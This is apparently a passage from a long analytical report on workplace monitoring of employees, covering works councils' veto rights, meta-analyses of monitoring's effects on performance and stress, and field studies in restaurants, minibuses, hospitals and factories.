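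Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, describe how workers similarly withhold information about pay. When a firm asks its staff how much of their wage they would give up for a certain benefit, those who want it badly pretend to want it only a little, because the firm would otherwise cut their pay by as much as they would accept. The firm doesn't learn what they want, and both sides miss bargains that would have suited them. Workers answer honestly only if they have some control over what the employer does with the answers. They may likewise hide a faster way of doing the job for fear that the firm will speed up the line.

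A works council's veto gives handlers more reason to trust limits on how their scores are used. If a works agreement says that the scores are for training only, the company cannot use them for dismissals without the consent of the council, whose voters include the workers facing dismissal. A council that can inspect the system's logs can also tell staff whether managers have kept to the rule. In interviews that Freeman and Lazear draw on, one manager said that councils were "more credible than management" when the news was bad. In a crisis, though, the council might let the company use the scores in exchange for fewer dismissals, and handlers who expect that will stay wary.

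An employer can also make its promise believable by deleting every score after a month, which leaves no ranking to misuse. In 2021 BVAU, a German association of employment lawyers, proposed replacing the veto with either a ban on using data that the employer gathered without consent or a binding declaration by the employer that it will not monitor. Workers could go to court over either one. But the employer would draft the declaration alone, and a dismissed handler would have to find out that the score had played a part and then sue.

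Concern for their reputation also restrains employers, but least when they are in trouble. In the 1920s many American firms voluntarily set up workers' councils, which at their peak covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and public utilities. When business worsened, many firms took back the councils' limited powers and cut wages and jobs without involving them. Some firms had set up councils only to keep unions out, so this history is an imperfect test, but it fits the handlers' fears.

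In September 2026 the TUC, Britain's national union federation, responded to a government consultation on workplace monitoring. Its response, *Make Work Pay*, cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The government had pledged to make employers negotiate over surveillance technology "with a view to agreement", which would not amount to a veto.

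### Why employers set up too few councils

If a believable promise is worth money, employers should want strong councils without any law to make them. Freeman and Lazear explain why they mostly don't. Let x be the council's power and R(x) the total gain that the firm and its workers have to divide. R rises at first, because better information leads to better decisions, and falls once managers have too little control. The workers' share, T(x), rises with their power throughout. The firm keeps [1 − T(x)] × R(x), and this is largest where

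R′(x) = T′(x) × R(x) / [1 − T(x)].

The right-hand side is positive, so R is still rising at the point the firm prefers. The firm stops there, before R reaches its maximum, because any further increase in R would be outweighed by the fall in the firm's share of it. Some invented figures show how this works.

| Council's power | Total gain | Workers' share | Workers receive | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
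| No council | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Comments on plans | 110 | 25% | 27.5 | 82.5 |
| Veto over monitoring and a few other matters | 120 | 35% | 42 | 78 |
| Veto over most decisions | 112 | 50% | 56 | 56 |

If the firm could choose, it would create a council that can only comment on decisions. The workers would choose one that can veto most of them. Both choices make the total smaller than it could be. If elections and meetings cost 4 a year, the commenting council leaves 106 to divide. The firm keeps 79.5 of that, slightly less than it has with no council, so it sets up none, although even this weak council would have raised the total. Freeman and Lazear conclude that the law has to require councils and should give them an amount of power between what the two sides want. They admit that legislators cannot observe the curve either, and leave open whether politics would do better than bargaining.

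Freeman and Lazear's argument depends on their assumption that workers cannot accept lower pay in exchange for more power. In the table, moving from comments to a limited veto gives workers 14.5 and costs the firm 4.5, so without that assumption, workers could accept 5 less in pay and both sides would be better off. Freeman and Lazear also think councils work best where industry-wide agreements set most of workers' pay, as in much of Europe, because a council then has less scope to use its power to raise wages.

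German studies from 1997 and 2001, cited in *Are the firm owners really worse off with a works council*, found lower profits in establishments with councils. This fits the theory, but workers may also be quicker to elect a council when a firm is doing badly. A later review, the Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, found small gains for both workers and firms and little shift in power. If that is right, Freeman and Lazear overestimated both the harm councils do to owners and the benefit to society of requiring them.

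### What employers have against a veto

Employers complain most about delay. The German employers' federation BDA objected in 2021 that talks with the works council over even a software update could last months, with a conciliation committee to follow. Nearly every manager in the interviews that Freeman and Lazear used named delay as a major drawback, and their model shows when consultation is worth the delay. A company might have time to try two call-scoring systems if it consults nobody, but only one if it talks to staff first. If each system chosen without staff has a 29% chance of working, the chance that at least one of the two works is 1 − 0.71², or just under 50%. Consultation is therefore worthwhile if it raises a single system's chance of working to 50%. It wastes time if workers know nothing useful that managers don't. Call handlers know which scorecard questions lead to low scores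 for good advice, but they seldom have anything to add about a security patch.

That is why the breadth of the German veto matters. The courts apply it to any device that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends, and almost any program that logs who did what could be used that way. Südwesttextil's *Modernisierung der betrieblichen Mitbestimmung* (2026), a position paper from the textile employers of south-west Germany, calls the result a boundless catch-all that delays even IT security and data protection measures. The association wants to limit the veto to tools that employers actually use for monitoring, and to give councils binding deadlines. Bitkom (2023) asked for a narrower change, an exemption for the data processing that IT security requires.

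Bitkom's exemption would take little protection away from workers, provided that nobody uses the security logs to check when people are at their desks. Limiting the veto to actual use for monitoring would bring back the commitment problem. An employer could collect detailed records for years with no monitoring in mind, and the council would get its say only when the purpose changed, if it heard about the change. Deadlines seem easier to defend, since they shorten the wait without removing the council's right to refuse. But if silence after a deadline counted as consent, a council with no technical adviser could lose its veto by being slow.

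Employers also argue that agreements go out of date. The BDA thinks the broad reading of the veto may have suited a video system of the 1980s but not tools that change constantly. If an agreement allows software to score transcripts against 50 questions, and a new version also rates the handler's tone of voice, a strict reading means the company must renegotiate or do without the update, while a loose one means staff get mood scoring that nobody agreed to. Negotiators can avoid much of this by limiting uses instead of describing the tool. For example, a rule that no score may count towards a dismissal makes sense whatever model does the scoring. Templates also save time. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, an annotated model agreement on AI from a publicly funded German research project, is meant both for councils and employers who cooperate well and for those with a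 history of conflict.

A council can also trade away its veto. In interviews, German managers described councils that gave up their say over holiday dates in return for pay above the industry rate. A council could sell its consent to call scoring for a bonus in the same way. This looks like extortion to the employer, and the workers who most hate being scored may not like it either. Councils can misjudge their workforce as well. Freeman and Lazear calculate that if 70% of staff favour a proposal, five members picked at random will have a majority against it 16% of the time. Elections can leave minorities worse off than random selection would. Workers whose accent the software mishears have the most to lose, but they may be too few to win a seat.

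Germany is still debating codetermination. In July 2025 the Bundesrat (2025), which represents the states, called for stronger works councils and argued that codetermination improves trust, motivation and the quality of decisions. A year later, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *German Government Reform Package* (2026), the federal government promised to make it easier to introduce software and AI without fundamentally questioning codetermination, with concrete proposals to be worked out first with unions and employers. In December 2026 unions and employers agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

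### One law for every workplace

Freeman and Lazear note that many small companies have no works council, even in Germany. A call handler in one of them has no veto over monitoring and depends on the law. A statute also protects workers whose council is weak. Council members who fear that the site will close may agree to almost anything, and a legal minimum makes some matters non-negotiable. The BDA wants collective agreements to take precedence over further EU law, which would make those matters negotiable again. A common rule also helps employers who would like to monitor less but worry about competitors who don't.

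Ernesto Klengel, a supporter of works councils, directs the Hugo Sinzheimer Institute, a labour law institute linked to the German unions. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026), he writes that councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI for their colleagues, but that standards set above the level of the single workplace will be essential in the medium term.

The drawback of limits set by law is that legislators have to write one text for hospitals, lorry fleets and law firms. For this reason, Rogers and Streeck (1995), in *The Study of Works Councils*, see councils as a local complement to general rules. California's failed bill shows the difficulty, since it might have conflicted with the state's own heat rules. A vaguer standard would only have left such cases to the courts.

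Enforcement is the other weakness of legal limits. The inspection model applies here, with the employer in place of the shirking worker. Suppose the law fines a company 20,000 euros for dismissing somebody based on a score alone, and one in 1,000 such dismissals reaches a court. The expected fine is 20 euros, less than the value of the manager's time that the score saved. Legislators can raise the fine, but the probability of being caught depends on somebody noticing. A works council is on site, knows the staff and can ask to see the system, so it can make a statute far more effective. Councils also need the law if Freeman and Lazear are right that employers will not voluntarily create strong ones.

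### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between employers, critics and the two camps in between is about facts, and the most basic question is whether monitoring improves work at all. The inspection model predicts that it will where people were shirking, while the multitask model predicts gains on the tasks the employer measures and losses on the others. If the average gain is close to zero, employers lose little from strict limits, and their case for monitoring has to rest on safety, legal duties and coaching.

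People also disagree about how much monitoring harms workers by causing stress, reducing their freedom and leading them to quit. If the harm is small, the case for outright bans is weaker, though Elizabeth Anderson would still object, because she opposes unaccountable power even when workers are content. If the harm is large, it is hard to justify letting employers set the limits, unless workers can easily find jobs without monitoring.

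Supporters of joint decision-making need to show that requiring a works council's consent changes what happens at work. A council might approve whatever the employer proposes, or negotiate a careful agreement that managers then ignore. In either case, its veto would add months of delay without protecting anyone, and general law would be better even if weakly enforced.

Finally, employers answer their critics by pointing out that a manager makes the final decision, and unions and legislators often demand that one does. This safeguard works only if the manager has the time, the information and the nerve to overrule the software. If managers approve nearly everything it proposes, a right to human review protects workers very little, and the limits would have to apply to what employers let the software judge.

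## What pooled studies find about performance, stress and attitudes

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether electronic monitoring improves work and how it affects workers, but individual studies have produced conflicting results. A meta-analysis pools such studies. The analyst converts each result to a common measure, the effect size, then estimates the average effect, how much it varies between studies, and which features of the studies, called moderators, go with larger or smaller effects (Morris, 2023).

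Most researchers on monitoring use a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, as the common measure. A correlation of zero between monitoring and stress means that monitored people are about as stressed as others, and a positive one means that they tend to be more stressed. Averages across studies usually give large studies more weight. If 200 people in one study show a correlation of 0.20 and 800 in another show none, the weighted average is 0.04, while a plain average would be 0.10. Analysts also report a 95% confidence interval, a range of averages compatible with the data. When that range includes zero, it remains unclear whether there is any effect.

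### Two meta-analyses from 2022

Two teams published large meta-analyses in 2022. An American team's study in *Personnel Psychology* covered 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers were more stressed however the monitoring was designed, but attitudes were better where it was open and less invasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) had already set out the method and initial results from 73 samples with 17,512 people. Its search included unpublished theses and conference papers as well as journal articles, which guards against the bias that arises because striking results are more likely to be published in journals.

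The team analysed two kinds of study separately. Some studies compare monitored people with an unmonitored control group, which gives the effect of monitoring as such. Others have no such group and compare, for example, open with secretive monitoring. Two researchers coded every sample for four features of the monitoring:

- Purpose is the reason that workers receive: to rate performance or prevent losses, to help them develop, to serve administration or safety, or no reason at all.
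- Invasiveness covers how many things the employer records, whether it records individuals or whole teams, who may see the data, and how much control workers have over the recording. Thoughts, feelings and bodily signals are the most invasive things to record, followed by location or video, and then output such as typing speed.
- Synchronicity is about timing, mainly whether the recording is continuous.
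- Transparency is how much workers know about all of this.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pools 233 effect sizes from 70 independent samples in 63 studies, selected from 9,617 search results. It includes experiments that switched monitoring on and off, comparisons of monitored and unmonitored groups, and surveys that asked workers how much monitoring they experienced. It excludes electronic checks on hand-washing in hospitals because hand-washing is a single, well-defined act, unlike a job. It also covers counterproductive work behaviour, which means deliberately breaking an organisation's norms, for example by loafing online or humiliating a colleague.

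| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | no separate figure | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Neither team found a reliable gain in overall performance, although Siegel and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that monitoring would raise it. The most favourable result for employers comes from the 2020 version of the American study, where monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 (interval 0.03 to 0.19) with performance on core job tasks alone. After adding 21 samples for the final paper, the same team concluded that there was no evidence of improvement.

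Both teams found that monitoring was associated with more stress, but to different degrees. Ravid and colleagues corrected their averages for the imprecision of questionnaires, which makes correlations look weaker than they are, but their uncorrected figure was still 0.17. Their figure compares monitored people with unmonitored people, while the German team also included surveys about the amount of monitoring. For job satisfaction, the 2020 interval is wide enough to include the German estimate. The agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both searched the same literature and must have pooled many of the same studies.

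The German study added counterproductive behaviour at a reviewer's suggestion, and the average comes from 11 samples with 2,815 people. The researchers suspect that workers see monitoring as a breach of trust and retaliate by misbehaving. That would fit the distrust argument, but only one of the samples came from a laboratory. The rest mostly show that monitoring and misbehaviour occur together, which would also happen if firms with a loafing problem were quicker to buy the software. Even so, the result is awkward for employers who monitor to stop misconduct, since they would hope to see less of it where workers are monitored.

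### How large a correlation of 0.1 is

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for. At 0.1, monitoring accounts for 1% of the differences in stress, and everything else, from workload to sleep, accounts for the other 99%. If half the people in a study are under monitoring and half are not, the correlation r also translates into a gap between the two group averages,

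d = 2r / √(1 − r²),

where d counts standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people differ. For r = 0.1 this gives 0.2 / 0.995, or about 0.2.

Suppose that stress follows a bell curve and that 20% of unmonitored workers are above a threshold for high stress. If monitoring moved the whole curve up by 0.2 standard deviations, about 26% would be above it. In a call centre with 1,000 staff, that is 60 more people under high stress. Most managers would notice the increase, though few individual workers could tell that monitoring was the cause. The 2020 figure of 0.19 is a correlation, equivalent to about 0.39 standard deviations, and would raise the share to about 32%.

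Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects like these probably have severe consequences, because people live with monitoring for hours a day over many years. That is a conjecture, since a pooled correlation can't show whether stress accumulates. People may also get used to monitoring. König, one of the three researchers, makes this argument about performance in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, saying that workers may briefly try harder and then go back to their routines.

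By the same arithmetic, if agents handle an average of 50 calls a day, with a standard deviation of 10, the German interval for performance (−0.06 to 0.03) corresponds to between 1.2 fewer and 0.6 more calls a day. An employer who pays supervisors to listen in is unlikely to recover the cost from an extra half a call a day. If AI makes checking almost free, that gain might be worthwhile, but only if the extra stress doesn't cost the firm more in sick leave and resignations.

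### Which kinds of monitoring go with less harm

The 2020 version has separate averages for each stated purpose. An asterisk marks an average whose interval excludes zero.

| Reason that workers received | Attitudes | Core job tasks | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating performance, preventing losses | −0.20* | 0.08* | 0.15* |
| Administration or safety | 0.05* | 0.20* | 0.16 |
| Development | 0.20 | too few studies | no studies |
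| None | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.19* |

Monitoring for safety or administration has the best results, and monitoring for no stated reason has the worst, with lower averages for both attitudes and performance. However, three of the four averages for attitudes come from only three samples each. Siegel and colleagues also compared purposes and could not confirm the pattern. In their data, monitoring without a stated reason went with slightly better performance (0.03) than monitoring to maintain performance (−0.04), but the intervals were too wide to separate the two. Giving staff a clear reason is sensible and costs nothing, but the pooled evidence that it raises output is weak.

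The findings on openness and invasiveness are firmer. Across 13 samples, workers who knew more about the monitoring had better attitudes, with a correlation of 0.24 (0.10 to 0.39). They also rated their treatment as fairer and felt more support from the organisation. Across 17 samples, workers had worse attitudes when monitoring was more invasive, with a correlation of −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.08). Workers with some control over the recording, such as when or how it happened, had better attitudes (0.24) and a greater sense of fairness (0.26). These correlations are about twice as large as those for monitoring itself, so how an employer monitors seems to matter more to attitudes than whether it does.

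This supports limits on monitoring, including limits that workers help to set, but only as far as attitudes go. In the 2020 version, just two samples compared stress under more and less open monitoring, too few to pool. None of the studies of monitoring for employee development measured stress. For more invasive monitoring, the average for stress was 0.15, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.37. Stress differed little between continuous recording (0.18) and occasional recording (0.21), or between tracking the task (0.17) and tracking the person, such as by camera or location (0.22). An employer who explains everything and uses the data only for coaching might spare staff the extra stress, but too few studies had tested this to say.

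The findings on performance are also confusing. More invasive monitoring was associated with lower performance (−0.22), though this average comes from six samples and its interval almost reaches zero. Yet monitoring the person, which the researchers class as more invasive than monitoring the task, was associated with better performance on core tasks (0.19), while monitoring the task had almost no association with it (0.01). Call scoring is closer to monitoring the task, because the software judges what the agent does on the call.

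Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress in studies where the system gave workers feedback, and −0.02 where it did not. For job satisfaction, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.10. The researchers suggest that the feedback was often useless, for example a count of the work already done. However, all 11 samples on stress without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. The stress comparison is therefore mostly between students in experiments and people at work, and cannot show that feedback caused the higher stress.

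### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect of zero could mean that monitoring never changes performance, or that it helps in some places and hurts in others. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true effects on performance have a standard deviation of 0.10 around their average. If the effects follow a bell curve around −0.01, about one in seven is above 0.10 and nearly one in five is below −0.10. In the call centre with 50 calls a day, those would be gains and losses of two calls or more. An employer who is sure that monitoring works in their own firm could be right, but they can't tell from the average.

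One likely source of the spread is task difficulty. Psychologists have long known that people with an audience tend to do easy or well-practised tasks better and difficult ones worse. In Aiello and Kolb's 1995 laboratory experiment on data entry, skilled participants keyed more when monitored, and less skilled ones keyed less. If half the studies used easy tasks and found a correlation of 0.10, and half used hard tasks and found −0.10, the pooled correlation would be zero, even though no study found zero. Neither meta-analysis separates simple from complex jobs, and Ravid and colleagues list job complexity as an open question.

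The multitask model predicts a different kind of cancelling out, with gains in the work that the employer measures and losses in the rest. Siegel and colleagues had enough data to analyze quantity and quality separately, and monitoring's correlation with each was −0.01. This is some evidence against the idea that monitoring usually makes people work faster but less carefully. It is a poor test of the model, though, because researchers can only pool data on quality that somebody measured.

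Of the 32 performance samples, 24 also come from laboratories. In one experiment undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Many such studies attach no consequences, such as bonuses or dismissal, to the result. Under the inspection model, checks deter only people who have something to lose, so an employer can fairly say that these studies leave the economic argument for monitoring untested. The eight samples from real workplaces gave an average of 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.11. The upper end would mean about two more calls a day for the call centre, so a modest gain at work remains possible, but the studies have not established one.

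The contrast between settings is sharper for stress, and it matters more for the critics. Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratories (0.00, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10), but a correlation of 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23) in workplaces. The workplace result can't establish that monitoring caused the stress, because almost all of those studies were surveys or comparisons of existing groups. The researchers found only three field experiments. Almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, which can show cause.

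This has at least two possible explanations. The first is that the correlation partly reflects things other than the effect of monitoring. Employers monitor most heavily where work is repetitive and fast, as in call centres, and such work may be stressful with or without monitoring. Most studies also measure stress by questionnaire, and a worker who is already exhausted may be more likely to notice or resent the recording, which would raise the correlation even if monitoring caused no stress. The second is that the laboratory sessions were too short and harmless to upset anyone, since folding paper aeroplanes for a researcher doesn't put a person's income at risk. The 2020 American figures support the critics' view somewhat, because all 21 samples on stress had an unmonitored group for comparison, but workers in a workplace study may not have been assigned to the groups at random. Monitoring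 probably does cause some stress, but how much of the 0.1 to 0.2 correlation it accounts for is less certain than either average suggests.

Employers also seldom introduce monitoring by itself. If a firm starts scoring calls and paying a bonus for good scores in the same month, and output rises by 5%, researchers studying that firm will attribute any effect of the bonus to monitoring. If the firm cuts staff at the same time, they will also attribute the stress of the heavier workload to monitoring. Siegel and colleagues found no research on which pay or personnel measures usually accompany monitoring, so they could not tell how much these measures contributed to their averages.

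Ravid attributes the lack of a performance gain partly to workers' workarounds, such as tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. A system that counts keystrokes records this as activity, so an employer who trusts the count will see an improvement that hasn't happened.

### Why earlier reviews reported gains

Until about 2020, the usual view was that monitoring improved performance. Siegel wrote in a doctoral dissertation that psychological research had mostly found positive effects on performance but harm to well-being and work attitudes. Carroll (2006) had reported a positive correlation between monitoring and performance in a meta-analysis, as had Backhaus (2019). Siegel and colleagues predicted a performance gain because of Backhaus's finding.

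Carroll looked only at monitoring that came with feedback. Feedback can help people whether a computer or a colleague collected the information, so the review measured the combined effect of monitoring and feedback. Siegel and colleagues found a hint that feedback matters, with a correlation between monitoring and performance of 0.05 in studies with feedback and −0.02 in those without, although both intervals include zero. Backhaus tested only study design as a moderator, so it remains unclear what kind of monitoring produced the gain.

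The measured effect of monitoring also depends on which kinds of performance are pooled. Ravid and colleagues (2020) found a clearly positive average effect on core tasks but not on all kinds of performance combined, because helping colleagues and learning new skills showed no improvement. Safety and administrative monitoring accounted for ten of the 26 core-task samples and had the highest average, so part of the gain came from monitoring that hardly resembles the scoring of individual workers.

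### Research since 2022

Newer reviews have not found a performance gain either. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) reviewed several strands of research and judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral. According to the Scientific American article, growing evidence suggests that police body cameras do not change the behaviour of officers or the public much in the long run.

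Some individual studies still find gains. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. Monitoring meant to develop staff and monitoring meant to prevent misconduct were both associated with better performance, partly because workers felt more confident in their abilities. Two measurements are better than one, but without a randomly chosen comparison group, the study cannot rule out that better-run firms monitor more. Adding these 223 people would barely change the German performance average, which already covers 9,497.

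Large surveys have strengthened the evidence linking monitoring to stress. In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 workers in Canada, described in Scientific American, people who thought their employer was watching them reported more pressure and stress and less autonomy and privacy. A European Commission working paper by Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used a survey covering all 27 EU countries to study algorithmic management. Workers under it had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and reported more stress. The link with lost discretion and a faster pace of work was strongest where software directed the work by setting the tasks or the speed, and workers exposed to several practices at once tended to fare worse. These findings fit Karasek's theory of strain well. Results differed widely between countries, which suggests that law and workplace customs also play a part.

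A smaller German survey gives less reason to hope that good design will remove the harm. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) uses 391 questionnaires from workers in 29 industrial organisations, who reported which of 15 monitoring techniques their employer used. An organisation's stress was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale for each extra technique its workers reported on average. Within an organisation, workers who reported more techniques than their colleagues were not reliably more stressed.

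The researchers then tested whether the link between monitoring and stress was weaker when the monitoring seemed meant for development rather than control, when supervisors involved their teams in decisions, or when the works council had more influence. None of these reliably changed the link. In organisations where staff thought the monitoring was for their development, more monitoring was associated with lower job satisfaction. With only 29 organisations, all volunteers, the study could easily miss a moderate benefit. The researchers also note that German law already protects workers, which may leave less for a good employer to add.

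Who sees the monitoring data seems to affect how people react, at least in imagined workplaces. *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a notice from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), reports that Wolff, Niessen and colleagues gave 886 people descriptions of workplaces with monitoring. When managers had access to the data, people expected a greater invasion of their privacy and more anxiety about being judged, and accepted the system less. Answers about imaginary workplaces deserve some caution, as the control games showed.

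This research bears only indirectly on AI monitoring. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, when computers could count calls but people had to judge them. Ravid and colleagues also found few studies of technology that reads feelings or bodily signals, which some employers now use. Having every call scored by an AI might add to workers' stress, or reduce it if they find the scores fairer than a supervisor's opinion.

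The closest pooled evidence on AI is about personnel decisions. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 73 samples with 24,578 people. When algorithms took part in these decisions, people saw the process as less fair, trusted it less and found the organisation less attractive as an employer. The strength of the reaction depended on how much the algorithm decided and on the type of interaction. The research covers job applicants as well as employees, and applicants who dislike a firm's software can apply elsewhere more easily than employees can leave.

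## What happened when workplaces began to monitor

In field studies, researchers follow real workplaces as monitoring begins and compare them with similar ones without it, which can reveal differences that the pooled averages hide. Performance rose in some of these studies, fell in others, and both rose and fell at the same time in one Indian factory.

### Theft and reckless driving

A waiter in an American chain restaurant can steal by pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale on the till. NCR, which makes tills, sells software called Restaurant Guard that searches sales records for signs of such theft and sends managers a weekly report on the waiters involved. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) analysed about two years of records from 392 restaurants in five chains. NCR's installers followed their own schedule, so the date a restaurant got the software probably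 had little to do with how much its staff stole. The researchers could therefore compare restaurants that had the software with others still waiting for it.

Detectable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose much more, by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, and sales of drinks, the main target of theft, rose by about 10.5%. The software flags only cases too blatant for a server to explain away, so some of the extra revenue may come from a drop in theft that it did not detect. The researchers think that servers also worked harder. Servers who can no longer steal can still earn more by selling more, because a bigger bill usually brings a bigger tip. The average tip also rose slightly as a share of the bill. In the multitask model, workers shift effort to whatever pays, which here was selling, a task the employer wanted done.

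Most of the change came from servers who stayed. Those with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but seldom within two weeks of a report about them, which suggests that they quit and that managers rarely dismissed anyone. Other staff worked about two hours more a week, perhaps because managers rewarded better behavior with extra shifts.

An older experiment with telemarketers tested the inspection model more directly. Staff earned bonuses for collecting pledges, and the company deducted any pledge it could not confirm. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes how the company then told staff about only some of the bad calls it had found, so that its checks looked laxer than they were. Cheating rose, as the model predicts. But many employees did not cheat more when they thought they could, so checking them closely gained the company nothing.

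In Nairobi most commuters travel in privately owned minibuses. A driver hands the owner an agreed sum each day and keeps the remaining fares, while the owner pays for repairs. A driver who leaves the road to get round a traffic jam therefore collects more fares, while the owner pays for any damage to the shock absorbers. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2020), in *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave a randomly chosen half of the owners an app with the data for six months. Drivers in both groups knew about the tracker, so the experiment measured the effect of giving owners the data, separately from any effect of having a tracker on board.

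In the final results, reported in UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024), the owners' repair costs fell by roughly 45%, and their profit was up almost 14% by the fourth month. The owners also cut the daily sum they demanded by about 5%, which reduced the incentive to take risks. The tracker cost $125, and the researchers estimated that it paid for itself in less than three months.

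Drivers took home about as much as before but worked around 10% longer, when 14-hour days were already normal, so their hourly earnings fell by about 9%. In the 2020 working paper, the researchers estimated that the job had become worth $31 (7%) less to the driver and $41 more to the owner, though a different version of the calculation found that both gained.

Even so, 98% of drivers said at the end that they preferred driving with the tracker, which the university attributes to greater trust between drivers and owners. However, the working paper reports that among the 60% of drivers who answered a text-message survey, 96% preferred the tracker but only a quarter said it had improved their relationship with the owner, and nearly three-quarters saw no change. Drivers who disliked the tracker may have been less likely to reply, and by then the owners in the comparison group had also used the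 app, so the survey could not compare the two groups.

### Clean hands, until the badges went

Hospital staff clean their hands fewer than half the times they should. Hand-washing is simple, so it ought to be an easy case for monitoring. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, followed 71 units in 42 hospitals that gave caregivers radio badges that registered when they used a sanitiser dispenser. The units adopted the badges at different times over three years, and the data covered more than 20 million occasions for hand-washing.

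Hand-washing compliance rose sharply on average. Staff without a badge did not change their habits, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, so a general campaign is unlikely to explain the increase. Compliance rose more in units where staff already took hand-washing seriously. The gains grew for nearly two years and then began to shrink. Three years after monitoring began, staff were using the dispensers about as often as in the first month, which was still more than before monitoring.

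Nine units later stopped using the badges, but their dispensers kept counting. Compliance in those units fell below its level before monitoring began. The inspection model predicts that compliance will return to its old level when checks stop, but not fall below it. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggested in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that fear of penalties had replaced the caregivers' own motives, so neither remained once the badges were gone. Dai added that the team had no data on the psychology.

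Hospitals chose which units would drop the badges, so another possible explanation is that they picked units where managers had already lost interest in hygiene. If Dai is right, though, an employer cannot try monitoring for a few years and then go back to how things were.

### Trousers and jackets

In late 2012 a large garment factory in India put scanners on some of its sewing lines. Workers scanned a tag on each garment before they worked on it, and a screen showed them and their managers how many pieces they had done. The factory did not tie the count to pay or discipline, and nobody analysed the data. Under the inspection model, a count with no consequences should have no effect.

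In *A Numbers Game*, Ranganathan and Benson (2020) compared a garment factory's production lines before and after monitoring began. They used the factory's measure of efficiency, which is the time a garment should take divided by the time it took. A line that needs 50 minutes for a 30-minute garment is 60% efficient.

| Lines | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers, with scanners (2 lines) | 64.2% | 73.0% |
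| Trousers, without (7 lines) | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Jackets, with scanners (1 line) | 68.8% | 63.9% |
| Jackets, without (2 lines) | 57.5% | 62.1% |

Compared with the other lines, efficiency rose by 8.1 percentage points on trousers and fell by 9.4 on jackets. Across all 12 lines, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a meta-analyst who had only that figure would record that monitoring made no difference.

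Ranganathan, who spent a year in the factory, explains the split by how workers treated the count of pieces they finished. Trouser workers made it a private game against themselves. One said the target was 75 pieces an hour, and with the scanner it was sometimes possible to reach 80. A jacket takes about 88 minutes to make, three times as long as a pair of trousers, and jacket makers saw their work as a craft. The count left out what they were proud of, and a supervisor described their feeling of "just being a number".

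The jacket result comes from a single production line, so anything else that went wrong on that line would look like an effect of the scanners. The researchers therefore also compared tasks within trouser production. Efficiency rose by about 5 points on simple tasks such as sewing in a care label, which should take 11 seconds, and fell by about 4 points on harder ones such as attaching a waistband, which should take 57. Both estimates are imprecise, but the pattern matches the comparison of garments.

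Around 2009 Ethan Bernstein, a Harvard researcher, studied one of the world's largest mobile phone factories, in southern China, where managers could see every line from across the floor. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes how three Chinese-born students took jobs on the lines without telling their workmates about the research. They found that operators knew quicker ways of working than the official ones and hid them whenever a manager came near. Each line kept a lookout. One operator said that without the need to hide things "we could finish production so much faster."

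Bernstein had planned to test the effect of more visibility, but he changed the experiment after an operator saw engineers hang a curtain between two lines and said it would be nice to have curtains all the way round. For five months, two randomly chosen production lines worked behind curtains on both day and night shifts. Their output rose from 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, while the other lines stayed at about 218. Adjusting for lasting differences between the lines reduces the estimated gain to about 7%. The night shift improved most. Its workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift, so they were probably not trying to impress a researcher.

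Operators behind the curtain learned each other's jobs and moved to wherever work was piling up. In the first week, the students counted 16 new ideas that the lines tried. Workers copied down the English error messages on their test computers and got an engineer to translate them, so they could fix simple faults without waiting for help.

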